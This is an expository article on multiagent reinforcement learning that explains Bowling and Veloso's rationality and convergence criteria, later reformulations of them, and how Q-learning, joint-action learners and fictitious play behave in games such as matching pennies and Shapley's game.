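# Rational and Convergent Learning in Games: Bowling and Veloso's Criteria, the Algorithms That Meet Them, and Their Critics

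## Games, policies and learners that share an environment

Multiagent learning is the study of agents that improve their behavior from experience while other agents do the same. It draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on several parties. Robot soccer teams and programs that bid against each other in online markets are typical applications. Learning is difficult in these settings because an agent's best behavior depends on what the others do, and the others are still changing.

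*Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) proposes two tests for a learner that shares an environment with others. The learner is rational, in the paper's sense, if it ends up responding as well as possible once the others settle on fixed behavior. It is convergent if its own behavior becomes fixed. Both tests rely on a few definitions, mostly from game theory.

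### Matrix games

A matrix game is a tuple $(n, A_{1 \ldots n}, R_{1 \ldots n})$, where $n$ is the number of players, $A_i$ is the set of actions available to player $i$, and $R_i$ is the payoff function that gives player $i$ a reward for every joint action, meaning every combination of one action per player. The players choose simultaneously. In a repeated game, the same players play the same matrix game many times, so they can learn from experience, which they cannot do in a single play.

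Two children's games are the standard examples. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 takes a dollar from player 2 if the coins match and pays player 2 a dollar if they differ. Rock-paper-scissors follows the usual rules, also for a dollar. The tables give player 1's payoffs, with player 1's actions on the left. Player 2's payoffs are the negatives of these, so both games are zero-sum.

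| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |

| Rock-paper-scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player who always takes the same action follows a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability $\alpha$ and player 2 with probability $\beta$. Player 1's expected payoff is $(2\alpha - 1)(2\beta - 1)$. Player 1 does best with $\alpha = 1$ if $\beta$ is above one half and with $\alpha = 0$ if it is below. A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against the other players' given strategies. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Veloso (2000) used this game to show that a player may have no strategy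 that is best regardless of the opponent.

At $\beta = 1/2$ the product is zero whatever player 1 does, so every strategy is a best response for player 1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. The only one in matching pennies lies at this value of $\beta$, because anywhere else at least one player would gain by changing. In rock-paper-scissors, the three actions earn the same only when the opponent plays each with equal probability, so the equilibrium is one third on each action. For example, against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, paper earns 25 cents a round on average, rock earns nothing and scissors loses 25 cents.

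Playing the equilibrium in these games guarantees an average payoff of zero against any opponent. It also averages only zero against an opponent who always plays rock, while playing paper would win a dollar every round. Much of the disagreement over how a learner should behave is about this tradeoff between playing safely and exploiting a particular opponent.

Every matrix game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, and some have several. For example, if two players each get a dollar for choosing the same side of a coin and nothing otherwise, both playing heads and both playing tails are equilibria. Two learners can therefore aim for different equilibria.

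### Stochastic games

In real tasks, the situation usually changes as the agents act. Bowling's doctoral thesis, *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (2003), uses stochastic games, which add states to a matrix game. The tuple becomes $(n, S, A_{1 \ldots n}, T, R_{1 \ldots n})$, where $S$ is the set of states. In state $s$, the agents choose a joint action $a$, each agent $i$ receives $R_i(s, a)$, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s, a, s')$.

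One of the thesis's test games is a version of soccer played on a grid of twenty cells. A state consists of the two players' positions and who has the ball, so there are $20 \times 19 \times 2 = 760$ states. Each player can move in four directions or stay still, and a goal gives the scorer a reward of 1 and the other player −1. A stochastic game with a single state is a repeated matrix game, and one with a single agent is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning.

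A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each of agent $i$'s actions in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state. A fixed rule need not be stationary. Tit-for-tat, for example, always repeats the opponent's last move, so its next action depends on the previous round.

Agents in a stochastic game care about the future as well as the next reward, and the usual way to add up rewards over time is to discount them. If all the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$ from state $s$, the value to agent $i$ is

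$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, E\{r_i^t \mid s_0 = s, \pi\},$$

where $r_i^t$ is agent $i$'s reward at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. One can also read $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the game ends after any given step. Best response and Nash equilibrium carry over with value in place of payoff, except that a best response must now have the highest value from every state. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, cite a 1964 theorem by Fink that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies.

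### When the others hold still

Suppose every agent except $i$ follows a stationary policy, and write $\pi_{-i}$ for their joint policy. Agent $i$ can then treat the others as part of the scenery. Averaging over their choices gives

$$\hat{T}(s, a_i, s') = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(s, a_{-i}) \, T(s, \langle a_i, a_{-i} \rangle, s'),$$

and the same average over $R_i$ gives a reward function $\hat{R}(s, a_i)$. Neither depends on time or on history, so what remains is an ordinary MDP with one agent in it. Bowling's thesis includes a one-player soccer game of this kind, in which the defender picks its moves at random and the attacker faces an MDP with 380 states. Matching pennies against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time reduces to something simpler still: a choice between an action worth 0.4 a round and one worth −0.4.

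An MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and an agent can find it without knowing $\hat{T}$ or $\hat{R}$ in advance. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the basic method. The agent keeps a table $Q(s, a)$ that estimates the discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it updates one entry:

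$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a) \right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, or step size (it has nothing to do with the probability of heads above). The table converges to the optimal values $Q^*$ under two conditions:

- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. One common way to arrange this is to take a random action with some small probability and the best-looking action otherwise.
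- The step sizes shrink at the right speed. Their sum must be infinite, so that the estimates can travel any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise in the samples averages out. Steps of $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots$ qualify.

The proof that Ozdaglar and colleagues sketch, due to John Tsitsiklis, depends on the environment being stationary. Let $D$ be a bound on the largest error in the table. Each update mixes in a new sample that uses the table's own estimate for the next state. Because $\gamma$ multiplies that estimate, the old error contributes at most $\gamma D$. The sampling noise fades because of the second condition. Eventually every error is below a bound slightly larger than $\gamma D$ but still smaller than $D$, and the argument repeats from that new bound. The errors in every round are distances from the same $Q^*$, which is fixed only because $\hat{T}$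 and $\hat{R}$ are.

### When the others learn too

If the other agents learn, $\pi_{-i}$ changes, and so do $\hat{T}$, $\hat{R}$ and $Q^*$. When the 70% heads player drifts to 30%, the value of heads falls from 0.4 to −0.4, although the payoffs stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected reward can change while the game and its own policy stay the same, which voids the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods. The shrinking step sizes that secured convergence now make the learner slow to adapt. A learner on the $1/k$ schedule gives its thousandth sample a weight of one thousandth, so its table mostly reflects the opponent's earlier behavior.

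Bowling's thesis also points out that the other agents' choices respond to the history of play, which includes the learner's own actions, so the learner helps create the changes it is trying to track. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, noted that Q-learning can still succeed without the guarantee if each agent's strategy eventually settles, which happens in some games but not in others.

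With no fixed optimum to aim for, one alternative is to judge a learner by the rounds it actually played. Regret does this. Let $r_t$ be the list of rewards that each of the learner's actions would have earned in round $t$, given what the others did, and let $x_t$ be the learner's mixed strategy in that round. Bowling, in *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning* (2004), defines total regret after $T$ rounds as

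$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_t(a) - r_t \cdot x_t \right),$$

that is, how much more the best single fixed action would have earned over the same rounds. An algorithm has no regret if, against every opponent, the average $R_T / T$ is at most zero in the limit.

Suppose an opponent shows heads in 70 of 100 rounds of matching pennies. A learner that tosses a fair coin expects to break even, while always showing heads would have won 40 dollars, so the learner's expected regret is 40. Regret can also be negative. If the opponent shows heads for fifty rounds and then tails for fifty, each fixed action breaks even overall, and a learner that switched at the right moment would have a regret of −100. The calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it ignores how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had shown heads every time. This is a serious omission when the opponent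 is adaptive.

Farina (2023) states in the MIT lecture notes *Learning in games* that if the opponents keep drawing their actions from fixed distributions, a learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ has an average policy that converges to a best response. The average policy is the mean of all the distributions the learner has used so far, and it can differ greatly from the actual policy, which is the distribution the learner is using now. For example, a player who alternates between heads and tails has an average policy close to fifty-fifty, but the actual policy always puts all the probability on one side.

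### What a learner can see

Algorithms for this problem differ in how much they need to know about the other agents. Assuming more knowledge makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply. In what Ozdaglar and colleagues call the minimal-information setting, a learner observes only the current state and its own rewards, and may not know that it has an opponent. Many update rules need more information because they use the whole reward list $r_t$, and calculating the rewards of untried actions requires both the learner's own payoff table and the opponent's action. In his 2004 experiments, Bowling avoided this requirement by keeping a running estimate of each action's reward and updating only the estimate for the action just played.

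The next assumption is that a learner sees the others' actions, which is all that Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* (2003) requires it to observe about their play. A stronger assumption is that it sees their mixed strategies, the probabilities with which they choose their actions. A learner that sees only actions has to estimate these probabilities. After 100 rounds against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, the observed share of heads will typically be off by about five percentage points, and an opponent who adjusts every round never supplies 100 samples of the same strategy.

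The strongest assumption about a player's knowledge is that it knows the other players' payoffs, which it needs in order to compute an equilibrium for itself. A learning rule that doesn't use the others' payoffs is called uncoupled. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) assumes that both players know both payoff tables and see each other's mixed strategies from the previous step, but its update formula needs less, since each player's step depends only on its own payoffs and the opponent's probabilities. AWESOME is also hard to rank by how much it needs to know, because it needs to see only actions during play but takes the whole game as known and computes an equilibrium before play begins.

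The term "independent learner" causes confusion. Claus and Boutilier used it for an agent that learns values for its own actions and ignores everyone else's, either because it can't see them or because it chooses not to. A joint-action learner instead keeps a value for every combination of actions. In a game with two players and two actions each, an independent learner stores two values and a joint-action learner stores four. Some recent work keeps to this usage. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) describes independent Q-learning as treating the other agent as part of the environment, and in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) players see only their own actions, observations and rewards.

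Ozdaglar and colleagues use "independent" to mean that the agents don't coordinate, and in two of their three settings the learner sees its opponent's actions. A convergence theorem for learners that are independent in this looser sense may therefore depend on information that Claus and Boutilier's independent learner never uses.

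## What the two criteria require

Bowling and Veloso's criteria describe what a learner should eventually achieve, regardless of what it can observe while learning. They address the moving target problem, in which an agent's best policy changes as the other agents learn. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning, points out that this can happen even if an agent's rewards depend only on its own actions and the current state, because the other agents still affect which state comes next.

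Bowling and Veloso chose neither to guarantee good results against every possible opponent nor to optimize for a single known type. A short proof in matching pennies shows that no algorithm can converge against every opponent and still respond well to those that play a fixed strategy. An algorithm built for one type of opponent has no guarantee against other types. Bowling made this point in his thesis about self-play, where all agents use the same algorithm. A designer who ignores self-play, he argues, assumes that the other players are "in some way inferior".

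### The definitions

Rationality requires that "if the other players' policies converge to stationary policies", the learner's policy converges to a best response to them. Convergence means that the learner "will necessarily converge to a stationary policy", usually provided that the other agents use algorithms from some stated class.

Both definitions depend on what it means for a policy to converge. Let $\pi_t(s_t, a)$ be the probability with which player $i$ takes action $a$ at time $t$, when the game is in state $s_t$. In Bowling's thesis, the policy converges to $\pi^*$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time $T$ such that

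$$|\pi_t(s_t, a) - \pi^*(s_t, a)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > T \text{ and all } a \in A_i.$$

Convergence is defined by the probabilities with which a player chooses actions, not by the actions themselves. Suppose a player in matching pennies shows heads with probability $1/2 + 1/t$ in round $t$, starting from round 2. This probability is within 0.01 of a fair coin after round 100 and within 0.001 after round 1,000, so the policy converges, even though the player still shows heads in some rounds and tails in others. A player who strictly alternates between heads and tails does not converge. Conitzer and Sandholm also require the strategy itself to converge, so matching long-run frequencies are not enough.

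The comparison also involves only the state the game is in at time $t$, so a policy can count as converged while it remains erratic in some state that play never reaches again. This cannot happen in a repeated game, which has only one state.

### Rationality

Stationary opponents leave the learner with an ordinary MDP, so a rational learner must at least be able to solve a single-agent problem. The criterion also covers opponents whose policies converge to stationary ones only in the limit and who may never play the same policy twice. The learner must still find a best response to the policies they are approaching.

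The rationality criterion requires nothing of a learner when the other players' policies never converge. Two learners whose policies cycle forever in matching pennies can both be rational, because neither faces an opponent whose policy converges. The no-regret requirement covers this case because it applies against every opponent. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent...*, describe having no regret against an arbitrary opponent as a tempting, stronger form of rationality, but they did not adopt it, because it is computationally hard in Markov games (another name for stochastic games).

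The criteria also set no deadline. A learner that plays at random for its first million rounds before adapting is as rational as one that adapts within ten. This is odd when rewards are discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its face value, so the criteria concern a stage of play that barely affects the agent's discounted return as measured at the start.

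The rationality criterion assumes only that the opponent's policy converges. Because that policy can converge arbitrarily slowly, no fixed number of samples guarantees that a learner will come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff against every such opponent. To bound the number of samples needed, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, assume that the opponent is stationary from the outset. They prove a bound that grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-8}$, which they describe as loose because a learner facing a stationary opponent has only a single-agent problem to solve.

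### Convergence

Convergence is easy to achieve on its own. A program that plays rock in every round converges against every opponent without learning anything. Convergence is hard to achieve only when combined with rationality, which rules out such programs.

The strength of the convergence criterion depends on the class of opponents, which the definition leaves open. Bowling suggests stationary players or rational players, and says that the ideal class would include most "useful" algorithms. Requiring convergence only against stationary players would add almost nothing to rationality, because a rational learner already has to find a best response to them. Bowling and Veloso mostly chose self-play. In 2001 they proved that their own algorithm, which learns faster when it is losing, is rational, but they supported its convergence with experiments.

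Self-play is a demanding test because each copy of the algorithm faces an opponent that adapts as well as it does. Wei and colleagues illustrate its practical justification with a market in which nobody can force traders to follow a particular rule, but someone can recommend an algorithm. If all the traders use it, convergence in self-play brings the market to an equilibrium. If the others stick to fixed habits instead, the traders who use the algorithm still do as well as possible against those habits.

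In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) point out a gap between these two situations. Suppose that in a three-player game, Ann and Bob use the same rational and convergent algorithm and Carl plays a fixed policy. Rationality guarantees Ann a best response only if Bob and Carl both settle on fixed policies, and nothing guarantees that Bob will. The guarantee of convergence in self-play does not apply, because Carl is not using the algorithm. The criteria therefore guarantee nothing to Ann or Bob, even though every player either uses a rational and convergent algorithm or plays a fixed policy.

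### Rational learners that settle are at an equilibrium

Neither criterion refers to Nash equilibrium, but the two together imply it. If every player uses a rational learning algorithm and every player's policy converges, the limits form a Nash equilibrium. Bowling argues that because each player's opponents converge to stationary policies, a rational player's policy must converge to a best response to them, so every limit policy is a best response to the others.

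1. The other players' policies converge to the stationary policies $\pi^*_{-i}$, so the premise of rationality holds for player $i$.
2. Player $i$'s policy therefore converges to a best response to $\pi^*_{-i}$.
3. It also converges to $\pi^*_i$. A sequence has only one limit, so $\pi^*_i$ is that best response.
4. The same reasoning applies to every player, so each limit policy is a best response to the rest, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

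In a game with several states, one should also assume that play keeps returning to every state. Otherwise the limit policies are not determined in the states that play stops visiting.

If every player uses a rational algorithm and their strategies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if the algorithms differ. So an algorithm that is rational and convergent in self-play always reaches a Nash equilibrium when all players use it. Conitzer and Sandholm cite a result by Hart and Mas-Colell, for learning in continuous time, that players need some knowledge of each other's payoffs to converge to Nash equilibrium. An uncoupled learning rule of the kind this result covers, which ignores the other players' payoffs, therefore cannot be both rational and convergent in self-play in every game.

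The theorem leaves open which equilibrium the players reach. In a game that pays two players a dollar each when they choose the same side of a coin, it is also an equilibrium for both to toss fair coins. This earns each player only 50 cents a round on average, but converging to it still meets the criteria.

Bowling summarizes the result by calling equilibria the fixed points of rational learning algorithms. This is true only in the sense that if the policies of rational learners converge, they converge to an equilibrium. Rationality doesn't guarantee that players stay at an equilibrium once they reach it. In matching pennies, every policy is a best response to an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability, so a player can drift toward heads and still meet the rationality criterion. The opponent then has a reason to change policy too.

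The theorem also shows that some learners cannot converge. Suppose two rational learners play matching pennies and each can play only pure policies, choosing heads or tails with certainty at any given time. A sequence of pure policies converges only if it eventually stops changing. If both players stopped changing, they would be at a pure equilibrium, and matching pennies has none. In fact neither player ever stops, because if player 1 settled on heads, player 2 would have to settle on tails, and player 1 would then have to switch to tails.

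A learner that can play only pure strategies can still be rational, because there is always at least one pure best response to a stationary opponent. Q-learning is the usual example, since it normally ends up with deterministic policies.

### No rational learner converges against everyone

Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, remark that no rational learning procedure can converge against all possible opponents. They do not prove this, but one can prove it using the game of matching pennies.

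Let the learner be player 1, who wants the coins to match, and let $\alpha_t$ be the probability that it shows heads in round $t$. The opponent can see $\alpha_t$ and does the following:

- It shows heads in every round until $\alpha_t$ exceeds 0.9.
- It then shows tails in every round until $\alpha_t$ falls below 0.1.
- It goes back to heads and repeats the cycle.

If the learner is rational, each of these phases must end. Suppose a heads phase lasted forever. The opponent's policy would then converge to "always heads", and the only best response to that is to always show heads. So $\alpha_t$ would converge to 1 and pass 0.9, which ends the phase. The same reasoning applies to tails phases. The opponent therefore goes through infinitely many phases, so $\alpha_t$ is above 0.9 infinitely often and below 0.1 infinitely often, and has no limit.

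The proof also works for the many algorithms that learn from random samples and are rational only with probability one, because there are only countably many phases and each ends with probability one. The opponent does not need to see $\alpha_t$. It can end a phase once the learner has matched it in 90% of that phase's rounds, as long as it raises the minimum phase length each time so that lucky streaks can't keep ending phases. Powers, Shoham and Vu's 2007 version of the claim adds "in finite time", which is unnecessary because this learner fails to converge even with unlimited time.

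The opponent in the proof is contrived and not itself rational. Against a player who shows heads with a fixed probability of 70%, it would keep showing heads and lose an average of 40 cents a round, when showing tails would win it an average of 40 cents. The result therefore doesn't rule out guarantees against narrower classes of opponents, including self-play. But a rational algorithm can be guaranteed to converge only if the class of opponents is restricted in some such way.

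The definition of rationality is flawed as worded, because a subtler version of the same opponent prevents any algorithm from meeting it in matching pennies. Instead of always showing heads, this opponent shows heads with probability 3/4 until $\alpha_t$ exceeds 0.9. It then drops to 3/8 until $\alpha_t$ falls below 0.1, rises to 9/16, drops to 15/32, and so on, halving its distance from 1/2 at each change. Each phase must end if the learner is rational, because an opponent that stayed at 9/16 would be stationary, and the learner would have to converge to the only best response. The opponent's policy therefore converges to a fair coin, as the premise of rationality requires, but the learner's policy swings back and forth forever.

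The flaw does little harm in practice, because choosing the wrong side costs less and less. At 9/16 the better action is worth 25 cents a round more than the worse one, and at 15/32 only 12.5 cents. The simplest repair is to require only that the learner's policy approach the set of best responses. Every policy is a best response to a fair coin, so a learner that keeps switching sides meets this requirement. The theorem about equilibria still holds, because if a policy converges and approaches that set, its limit is in the set.

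### Later versions of the criteria

Later authors often cite the criteria from the journal version, *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002). Many reword the criteria slightly, in ways that affect what an algorithm has to do.

| Work | When the learner must best-respond | What must happen in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling and Veloso | The others' policies converge to stationary ones | The learner's policy converges to a stationary one |
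| Powers and Shoham | The same, but the best response is "in the stage game" | The same |
| Conitzer and Sandholm | The others play fixed strategies after some round | Strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, with probability one |
| Wei and colleagues | The opponent plays a stationary policy | Policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria |
| Chen and colleagues, when counting samples | The opponent plays a stationary policy | The expected gain from deviating falls below $\varepsilon$ |

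Conitzer and Sandholm avoid the word "rationality" because in economics it already means choosing what best serves one's own preferences. Game theorists also use "rational learning" for a procedure, described by Powers and colleagues, in which an agent starts with a probability distribution over its opponent's possible strategies, plays a best response, and updates the distribution as it observes the opponent's moves. An algorithm can be rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense without keeping such a distribution.

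Powers and Shoham's paraphrase adds a reference to the stage game, the matrix game that the players repeat. This addition leaves out games with several states, where a best response may give up reward now to reach a better state. In a repeated game, the addition makes no difference if the opponent is truly stationary, because the learner cannot affect that opponent's later moves. It matters for an opponent like tit-for-tat, whose play may settle only because the learner's does. The learner then has to find the best response to the moves that tit-for-tat ends up making, rather than to the rule that produces them.

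The largest differences are in the premise of rationality. Bowling and Veloso's is the most demanding, since it covers opponents that approach a stationary policy without ever reaching it. Two learners in self-play typically do exactly this, so the theorem about equilibria needs the original wording. It fails under Conitzer and Sandholm's premise, which covers only opponents that stop changing after some round. For example, suppose a learner can see its opponent's mixed strategy. In round $t$ it shows heads with probability $1 - 1/(t+1)$, unless the opponent used exactly the same strategy in the last two rounds, in which case it plays a best response to that strategy. This learner finds a best response to any opponent that eventually stops changing. In self-play, however, neither copy ever sees the same strategy twice, so both converge to always showing heads, and in matching pennies player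 2 then loses a dollar every round. Conitzer and Sandholm exclude such cases by separately requiring convergence to a Nash equilibrium in self-play.

The impossibility result no longer holds if the opponent has to be stationary from the first round, as in the version that Wei and colleagues use. Consider a learner that knows the game and sees its opponent's mixed strategy. It begins with its part of a precomputed equilibrium and switches to a best response if the opponent plays some other fixed strategy from the start. If the opponent ever changes strategy, the learner returns to the equilibrium and stays there. This learner converges against every opponent, reaches a Nash equilibrium in self-play, and best-responds to every opponent that never changes. But it permanently stops trying to best-respond to an opponent that changes its strategy once by a tiny amount, which Bowling and Veloso's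 premise would not allow.

The algorithm of Wei and colleagues doesn't rely on such a trick, since it doesn't need to see the opponent's actions, let alone its strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm make the related point that a learner that can see the others' mixed strategies can check directly whether they are stationary, and so can pursue the two goals separately.

Some papers also loosen what counts as a best response. Chen and colleagues' learner aims for a smoothed best response, which gives every action a probability proportional to $\exp(q/\tau)$, where $q$ is the action's estimated payoff and $\tau$ is a temperature. Against the 70% heads player, heads is worth 0.4 and tails −0.4, so the smoothed response shows heads more than 99.9% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$ but only 69% of the time at $\tau = 1$. An algorithm that is rational in the smoothed sense may therefore fall well short of the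 best payoff unless the temperature is low.

The meaning of "convergent" has also changed. Bowling and Veloso require the players' policies to settle on a single stationary limit, while convergence to the set of Nash equilibria would allow the players to keep moving within the set. The two requirements agree when the equilibrium is unique and the algorithm is rational in the original sense. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) describes its method as "both rational and convergent", but it proves convergence only for the value of the game, and only to a neighborhood of the equilibrium value. This is weaker than convergence of policies, because different policies can have the same value. In matching pennies, for example, a fair coin played against any strategy gives the equilibrium value of zero.

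*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still includes both criteria among five goals for multiagent learning, which it takes from a 2007 article by Shoham and others. The five are convergence in self-play, best responses to stationary opponents, reaching an equilibrium, a guaranteed minimum payoff, and social welfare. Under Bowling and Veloso's original premise, the equilibrium goal would be redundant in self-play, but it is not when rationality covers only opponents that are already stationary. According to the survey, no existing algorithm achieves all five goals in general games.

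## Algorithms that are rational but do not converge

Bowling calls an algorithm a best-response learner if it looks for the best reply to what the other players are doing, without trying to compute an equilibrium. Such learners tend to be rational, because the problem they have to solve stops changing once their opponents settle on fixed policies. They fail to converge in games like matching pennies, where each player's best reply gives the other player a reason to change.

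### Q-learning

A repeated game has only one state, so a Q-learner can ignore future rewards and keep one estimate per action. After playing action $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it updates

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha \left( r - Q(a) \right)$$

and, unless it is exploring, plays the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning is rational if its exploration fades, because each estimate approaches the action's true average payoff when the opponent's policy converges. But apart from exploration it plays only pure policies, so two Q-learners can never settle in matching pennies.

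Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, analyzed how two Q-learners behave in every type of two-player, two-action game, assuming that they explore at a fixed rate $\varepsilon$ and take infinitely small learning steps. In matching pennies, each learner keeps switching its preferred action, and the share of time it spends on heads approaches one half. Wunder and colleagues count this as convergence because they look at the mix of actions over a short stretch of play. But in any given round each learner's policy is nearly all heads or nearly all tails, so the policies do not converge in Bowling and Veloso's sense.

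In the game Spoiled Child, even the mix of actions keeps changing. A parent either spoils or punishes a child, who either behaves or misbehaves. The only equilibrium is mixed, and it gives the parent 0.67 and the child 1.5 on average. If the parent spoils and the child behaves, they get 1 and 2, which is better for both. Once both learners prefer those actions, their payoff estimates rise above the equilibrium level, and they keep choosing them for a while. Eventually the child discovers through exploration that misbehaving gives a payoff of 3. The parent responds by punishing, and the cycle starts again.

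### Joint-action learners

A joint-action learner, also known as an opponent-modeling Q-learner, observes what the others do. It applies the Q-learning update to the value of the joint action just played, $Q(a_i, a_{-i})$, and counts how often the others have chosen each combination $a_{-i}$. If $C(a_{-i})$ is that count after $n$ rounds, the learner plays the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \frac{C(a_{-i})}{n} \, Q(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

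If the opponent settles on a fixed policy, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities, so this learner is also rational. Like Q-learning, it fails to converge because it always picks one action.

Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners had only a slight advantage over independent Q-learners when two agents earned 10 for coordinating and nothing otherwise. A joint-action learner revalues all its actions whenever its counts of the other agent's actions change, while a Q-learner has to try an action again to find out that its value has changed. But the joint-action learners chose actions by a rule that depends on each action's expected value, which is roughly the number an independent learner estimates.

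### Fictitious play

A joint-action learner that knows the payoffs from the start is doing fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player plays a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. If $y_t$ lists how often the opponent has played each action so far and $A$ is the player's payoff table, the player chooses

$$i_t \in \arg\max_i \, (A y_t)_i.$$

Fictitious play is rational because the frequencies approach whatever policy the opponent settles on. But if the opponent tosses a fair coin, its counts of heads and tails keep overtaking each other, so the player keeps switching. The player then meets only the weaker version of the criterion, which requires its policy to approach the set of best responses.

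In self-play, the average policy of fictitious play can converge even when the actual policy does not. Suppose both players in matching pennies use fictitious play, starting with no observations and choosing heads whenever the two sides look equally good. Player 1 plays heads for 3 rounds, tails for 7, heads for 11, tails for 15 and so on, each run four rounds longer than the last. The actual policy keeps switching between all heads and all tails, so it never converges. But the runs grow more slowly than the total number of rounds, so each new run changes the average less than the one before. Around round 10,000, a run lasts nearly 300 rounds, yet player 1's overall share of heads stays within one percentage point of half.

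Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average policies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. That is enough for computing an equilibrium, but players who are paid every round can earn less than the equilibrium payoff even when their average policies converge. In one game, two players get a dollar each for showing the same side of a coin. If player 1 starts out slightly more inclined to expect tails and player 2 to expect heads, player 1 shows tails and player 2 shows heads. Each then expects the other to repeat that choice, so both switch and fail to match again, and this continues forever. Both average policies converge to fifty-fifty, an equilibrium worth 50 cents a round to each player, but the players earn nothing.

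Even the average may fail to settle on a single policy. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied zero-sum games with a range of equilibria. In one, player 1 chooses between two rows and player 2 among three columns. In the first two columns, player 1 gets a dollar if the row and column numbers match and nothing otherwise. The third column always pays player 1 25 cents. Player 2's equilibrium policy is to always choose the third column, and player 1 may put any probability from 25% to 75% on the first row. While player 1's average is inside that range, player 2 keeps choosing the third column, which adds the same amount to both of player 1's running totals. Player 1 therefore keeps preferring the same row and repeats it until its average leaves the range. Moon proved that in games of this kind no way of breaking ties makes the average converge to a point,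 if the player starts with no prior beliefs.

The average can also converge very slowly. The usual measure is the duality gap, the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's average policy. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after $t$ rounds the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as fast as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed, for every whole number $k \geq 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$. They checked the proof by computer. Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds at Karlin's rate, but 256 times as many in the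 game for $k = 8$, which has 76 actions per player.

### Shapley's game

Outside zero-sum games, the average policies may not approach an equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley gave the first example in 1964. The version below is from *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024). Player 1 earns a dollar for choosing the same number as player 2, and player 2 earns a dollar for choosing the number that follows player 1's, with 1 following 3. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

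| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number with probability one third. Suppose both players use fictitious play and start with 1. Player 2 moves to 2, player 1 follows, player 2 moves to 3, player 1 follows, and so on around a cycle of six action pairs. The runs of each pair grow exponentially (Ganzfried, 2022, *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*). If players stick with their current action when there is a tie, the first nine runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds.

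Eventually each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up about a third of all the rounds so far and keeps moving the average by a large amount. Each number's share of a player's past choices swings between about 13% and 59% and never settles at 33%. In matching pennies each run is only four rounds longer than the last, so the average converges.

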